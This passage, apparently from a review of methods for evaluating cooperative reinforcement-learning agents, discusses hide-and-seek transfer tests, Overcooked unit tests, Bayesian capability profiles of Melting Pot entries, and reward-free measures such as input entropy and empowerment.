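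Two programs by the same model may not be real strangers, however, because copies of one model are likely to choose the same way between equally good options. Chirra and colleagues partly address this by showing that programs from different companies' models also worked together. The models could also have read about these games, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six kitchen layouts when asked. Earlier in 2026, other researchers had found that programs by older models cooperated poorly even in simple games. Those models had to write their programs in one go, so the improvement may be partly due to being able to test and revise.

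Serious Hanabi players often follow written conventions that no newcomer, not even one of these models, could deduce from the rules. When Chirra and colleagues gave the models one such set, the models' programs did better than earlier methods when playing with a bot that follows it. A tester can likewise tell an agent the convention, or allow it some practice episodes, and then measure again. If its score recovers, the agent lacked information rather than ability.

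After training against the ring attack, KataGo still lost to new versions of it. Perhaps much more training would fix this. The human experts, though, understood the trick after studying the adversary's games.

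## Can targeted tests show what an agent is able to do?

A tester can check for a particular ability by setting tasks that should be hard without it. Scores with new partners don't give this information, because they don't show which ability the agent lacks if its score drops, or which is responsible if its score holds up.

### Five tests for hide-and-seek agents

The hide-and-seek agents that Baker and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2019 plainly learned new skills, but their reward was a poor guide to when they learned them. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab the boxes and ramps, move them and lock them in place. At each step, every hider gets +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise, while the seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of the episode, the seekers can't move and nobody gets a reward, so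 the hiders have time to prepare.

At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts out of boxes and lock the boxes in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort and jump in. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building their fort. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box underneath it. The hiders then learned to lock every box they weren't using.

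The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned this last defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. The researchers therefore identified the stages by watching episodes and measuring things such as how many boxes the hiders locked before the seekers could move. These measurements are also incomplete, since the distance a box travels, for example, doesn't show which way it went.

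They therefore built five tests with the same kinds of objects.

| Test | Task | Result for agents trained in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide left or right behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than agents trained to explore |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both comparisons |
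| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Building from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Building a shelter | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as untrained agents, but slower to learn |

In four of the tests, the researchers took a network trained in hide-and-seek, reset its last layer to random values and trained it further on the new task. They compared it with a network trained from scratch and with one first trained with rewards for reaching situations it had rarely visited. For object counting, they froze the hide-and-seek network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from the network's memory.

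The shelter result is the strangest, because these agents had built forts for most of their training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were "entangled" and therefore hard to reuse. On this view, the agents carried over useful ways of representing what they saw, which helped in some tests, but they did not carry over the skill of building.

The procedure also made the skill hard to reuse. A network's last layer turns its internal representation into actions, so resetting that layer leaves even an expert builder unable to build. The tests had no seekers, and the researchers set the inputs that normally describe the preparation phase to zero, so an agent that had learned to build while the seekers were frozen no longer had those cues. A failed transfer therefore shows only that the earlier training didn't speed up the new learning, not that the agent couldn't build.

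Agents taken from the first stage, before they used any objects, did about as well on the building tests as agents from later stages, which is further evidence that these tests missed the skill. The lock and return test worked more as intended, with scores that rose at every stage and ended 20% higher than they began. Agents from the first stage were very good at object counting, but later ones lost the ability.

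A good final score doesn't prove that the agent already had the skill either, since the further training may have taught it. Untrained networks also learned to build the shelter, so only the difference between their scores and those of the already trained networks is informative. In object counting, if each box is equally likely to go either way, an agent that always answers "three to the left" is right 31% of the time without watching. Each test involves only one agent, so none measures teamwork. The hiders did share work, though: teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

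A tester can avoid the problem of relearning by changing the game without retraining the network. Baker and colleagues ran the trained agents with up to six hiders or four ramps, more than in training, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually. This suggests that the hiders hadn't memorised a fixed routine. But the seekers faced the same unfamiliar conditions and may have got worse too.

### Unit tests for cooperative agents

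Programmers check software with unit tests, in which they write down an unusual input and the correct output, then see whether the program produces that output. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote similar tests for agents that play Overcooked. In their version of the game, two cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, and serve the soup in a dish for 20 points.

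Each test puts the agent in a staged situation where a person could easily see what to do, and gives the agent limited time to do it. Some situations, such as a finished soup left on a counter, are unusual regardless of the partner. Others depend on the partner. If the agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup, it should get out of the way. If the partner has stopped moving, the agent should take over the partner's jobs, which seems to require remembering that the partner hasn't moved for a while. The researchers varied details such as the starting positions because a learned agent can fail over something as irrelevant as an extra dish on a counter.

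They ran the tests on two simple models of human players, one that imitates recorded games and one that plans its next task. They also measured each model's average reward with a range of partners.

| Model | Average reward | Unusual situations | Unusual partners | Partners that call for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Plans its tasks | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |

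The planner earned only 8% more reward but passed nearly four times as many of the tests with unusual situations. An imitator does well as long as the game resembles the games it copied, and ordinary play mostly does.

Changes in training also affected reward and test scores differently for agents trained by reinforcement learning. When Knott and colleagues used moments from human games as starting points for training episodes, the agents generally passed more tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. Training them with a mixture of imitators and planners instead of imitators alone raised their reward but left their test scores about the same. None of the agents trained in this 2021 study scored above 65% on the tests. In 2026, programs that language models wrote for Chirra and colleagues did well with new partners in a successor to this kitchen, although they didn't take these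 tests.

An agent can pass most of the memory tests without memory. The planner, at its most capable settings, passed 75% of them, although it keeps no record of what its partner has done, apart from detecting when it is stuck itself. This is probably because a cook who always does the most urgent job will take over from an idle partner without noticing that the partner is idle.

In the corridor, a tester might pair each agent with a partner that stands still, and pass the agent if it clears the rubble by step 12. The unconditional waiter fails, as intended, but the blind agent, which makes its clearing movement at step 10 of every episode, passes along with the conditional waiter. To distinguish these two agents, the tester can add one partner that clears the rubble at step 5 and another that is visibly on its way but doesn't clear it until step 15. With these partners, an agent passes if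 it never makes the clearing movement.

| Agent | Partner stands still | Partner clears at step 5 | Partner clears at step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Unconditional waiter | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Conditional waiter (ten steps) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Blind agent | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Agent that watches its partner | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Failing with the last two partners shows only that the agent doesn't adjust to a partner that is about to do the work. The comparison between the idle partner and the slow one is useful because, up to step 12, those two episodes differ only in what the partner is doing. An agent that goes only by the clock and the rubble therefore can't pass both. An agent could still pass all three tests with the rule "clear the rubble unless the other agent is moving". An agent using this rule would fail with a partner that paces without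 clearing any rubble, but a slightly longer rule would handle that partner too.

A unit test depends on its designer having thought of the right situations, and on each situation having one correct response. Knott and colleagues discarded the few situations where the right response was debatable, and they warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove an agent robust. Training an agent on the published tests would also make them much less informative.

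### Capability profiles

Staging situations takes a lot of work. A tester who already has results from many different scenarios can instead try to infer the agent's abilities from the pattern of those results, which is called building a capability profile. Someone labels each scenario with the abilities it demands, and a statistical model estimates which abilities would best explain where the agent did well and badly.

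Suppose a tester labels corridor episodes as demanding initiative if the partner never clears. The unconditional waiter earns 1 in the unlabeled episodes and 0 in the labeled ones, so the model would estimate its initiative at close to zero. If 90% of partners clear, the waiter still has a higher average return than the clearer, but its profile shows its low initiative.

The contest report by Trivedi and colleagues included a first set of profiles for eight Melting Pot entries. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, then built a model of social abilities for all 26 entries they analysed. They started from 16 labels the contest's organisers had given the scenarios. They removed three as duplicates, because some labels always occurred together, and six more because scores weren't lower in scenarios with those labels. The remaining seven were reciprocity, following conventions,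 teaching, forgiveness, dealing with newcomers, acting under time pressure, and visiting an unfamiliar majority.

For each entry, the model estimates an ability θⱼ between 0 and 1 for each demand j, and a "base chance" ρ for demands that are absent. It predicts the score in a scenario as

λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ₇, where λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario has demand j, and λⱼ = ρ if it doesn't

The Bayesian model starts with every value of θⱼ equally likely, then gives more weight to values that make the observed scores more probable. Because the model multiplies the factors, strength in one ability can't fully make up for the lack of another.

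One entry from the winning team had a base chance of 0.84 and a reciprocity of 0.42. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its predicted score is 0.84⁷, or about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the prediction drops by half, to about 0.14.

The profiles and the ranking differ in several places. Tešić and colleagues found that some low-scoring entries had clearly higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions than some entries that outscored them. In the full list of estimates, which includes entries that the model predicts less well, an entry from another team has a reciprocity of 0.83, twice that of the winning team's entry. The winning team's entry has a much higher estimate for visiting, at 0.97 against 0.52.

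High-scoring entries also tended to have a higher base chance. It was 0.84 for the winning team's entry and 0.76 for one much further down. Raised to the seventh power, these give predicted scores of 0.29 and 0.15 in scenarios with no demands. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't help. This is plausible for a winner with hand-coded policies that shot outsiders, but the base chance covers everything the labels leave out, including finding the way to an apple quickly.

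How much we should trust the profiles depends partly on how well they predict scores. Trivedi and colleagues compared the average squared error of three methods for the eight entries in the first set. Always predicting an entry's mean score gave an error of 0.042, using the profiles gave 0.025, and a standard machine-learning model that produces no profile gave 0.012. In the later study, the profiles again predicted better than the mean for most entries but were slightly less accurate than the best models without profiles. For several entries, no method predicted well, so Tešić and colleagues interpreted only profiles that accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

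Even these figures are weak evidence of how well the model would predict results in new situations. Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes and held back a fifth of the blocks for testing, but blocks from the same scenario could appear in both the training and test sets. The model therefore predicted further results from scenarios that were already in its training data.

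The labels are a bigger weakness. Few scenarios demand teaching, so the estimate of the winning team's entry's teaching ability ranges from 0.61 to 0.93, compared with 0.38 to 0.45 for reciprocity. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to. In the public scenarios, partners that reciprocate appear only in Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma, and in the first set of profiles the same entry was the worst of the eight at the prisoner's dilemma. Its low reciprocity estimate may only reflect trouble with that game. A tester could check this by putting the same demand into several games and giving each game a matching scenario without that demand.

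An agent can also get a high estimate for an ability it lacks, because the model uses only labels and scores. If a scenario is labelled as demanding that agents get on with newcomers, a high return earned by killing the newcomer and taking its territory will still raise the agent's estimate for that ability.

### Measures that use no reward

All these methods need someone to decide what counts as success. Another option is to measure general features of behaviour, such as how much of its environment an agent explores. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) tested three such measures on more than two billion steps of play in three Atari games and Minecraft. The agents included some trained for reward, some trained to explore, one that acted at random and one that did nothing.

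*Input entropy* measures the variety of what an agent sees. If p(x) is the share of time it spends seeing image x, its input entropy is −Σ p(x) ln p(x). The entropy is 0 for an agent that always sees the same image and about 2.1 for one that sees eight images equally often. *Information gain* measures how much an agent's experience reduces uncertainty about what each action leads to. *Empowerment* measures an agent's influence on what it sees next. In the version used here, it is the amount of information the next image gives about the action the agent just took.

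To make these calculations feasible, the researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They measured how human-like each agent was by the overlap between the images it saw and the images human players saw. The table gives the correlations across 26 combinations of agent and game.

| Measure | Correlation with similarity to humans | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
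| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy and information gain were better indicators than reward of whether an agent played like a person. They were weak indicators of reward, since input entropy's correlation of 0.54 with reward means it accounts for only about 29% of the variation. The correlations with human similarity are probably somewhat inflated, because four of the 26 combinations are the agent that does nothing, which ranked last on both measures in every comparison. Human similarity is also naturally linked to input entropy, since an agent that sees more images has more chances to see the ones that people saw.

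These measures easily detect an agent that does nothing, but not one that acts at random. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain, because turning the camera at random produces many different images. In Breakout, it had the highest empowerment, although the best agent earned about 18 times as much reward. This is partly because an agent's empowerment is zero if what it sees completely determines its action, since the next image can't reveal anything new about that action. An expert that always makes the best move can therefore score lower than an agent that presses buttons at random.

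Later work partly supports the measures. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), 24 adults and 26 children played Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal. Players with higher input entropy and empowerment made more discoveries, such as new tools, but information gain didn't predict how many they made. This may be because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Input entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so variety may be the better sign of progress early on and control later.

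Some of this agreement may come from how long people played. Lidayan and colleagues summed empowerment over every situation a player had met, and some children stopped early, which left them less time to accumulate empowerment or discoveries. The game's achievements also cover all the meaningful changes a player can cause, which is close to what empowerment is meant to capture.

A measure that doesn't use reward still depends on someone's judgement about what matters. Lidayan and colleagues described each situation by the object in front of the player, the player's possessions and any recent gain in health or food, and note that their results are sensitive to this choice. Baker and colleagues had the same problem when they rewarded agents for reaching rare situations. Agents moved boxes a lot when a "situation" meant only where the boxes were, and much less when it included everything the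 agents could observe.

In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) sort behaviour into groups instead of scoring it. They train a neural network to compress the record of an episode into a short code for the team and one for each agent, and to reconstruct what the agents did from those codes. Episodes with similar codes form a cluster. In one task, three agents earn rewards by climbing any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar returns, but the codes showed that only one of the three agents behaved the same way in both. When they applied the method to the hide-and-seek agents, the clusters closely matched the labels human experts had given the agents' strategies.

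Clustering groups behaviours without scoring them, so an agent has no score to exploit, but it also doesn't show whether a behaviour is skilled. In Pina and colleagues' warehouse, the code of the robot that stayed still would probably be separate from the carriers' codes. A person would still have to watch the episode to find out whether that robot was idle or was keeping out of the way for a good reason.
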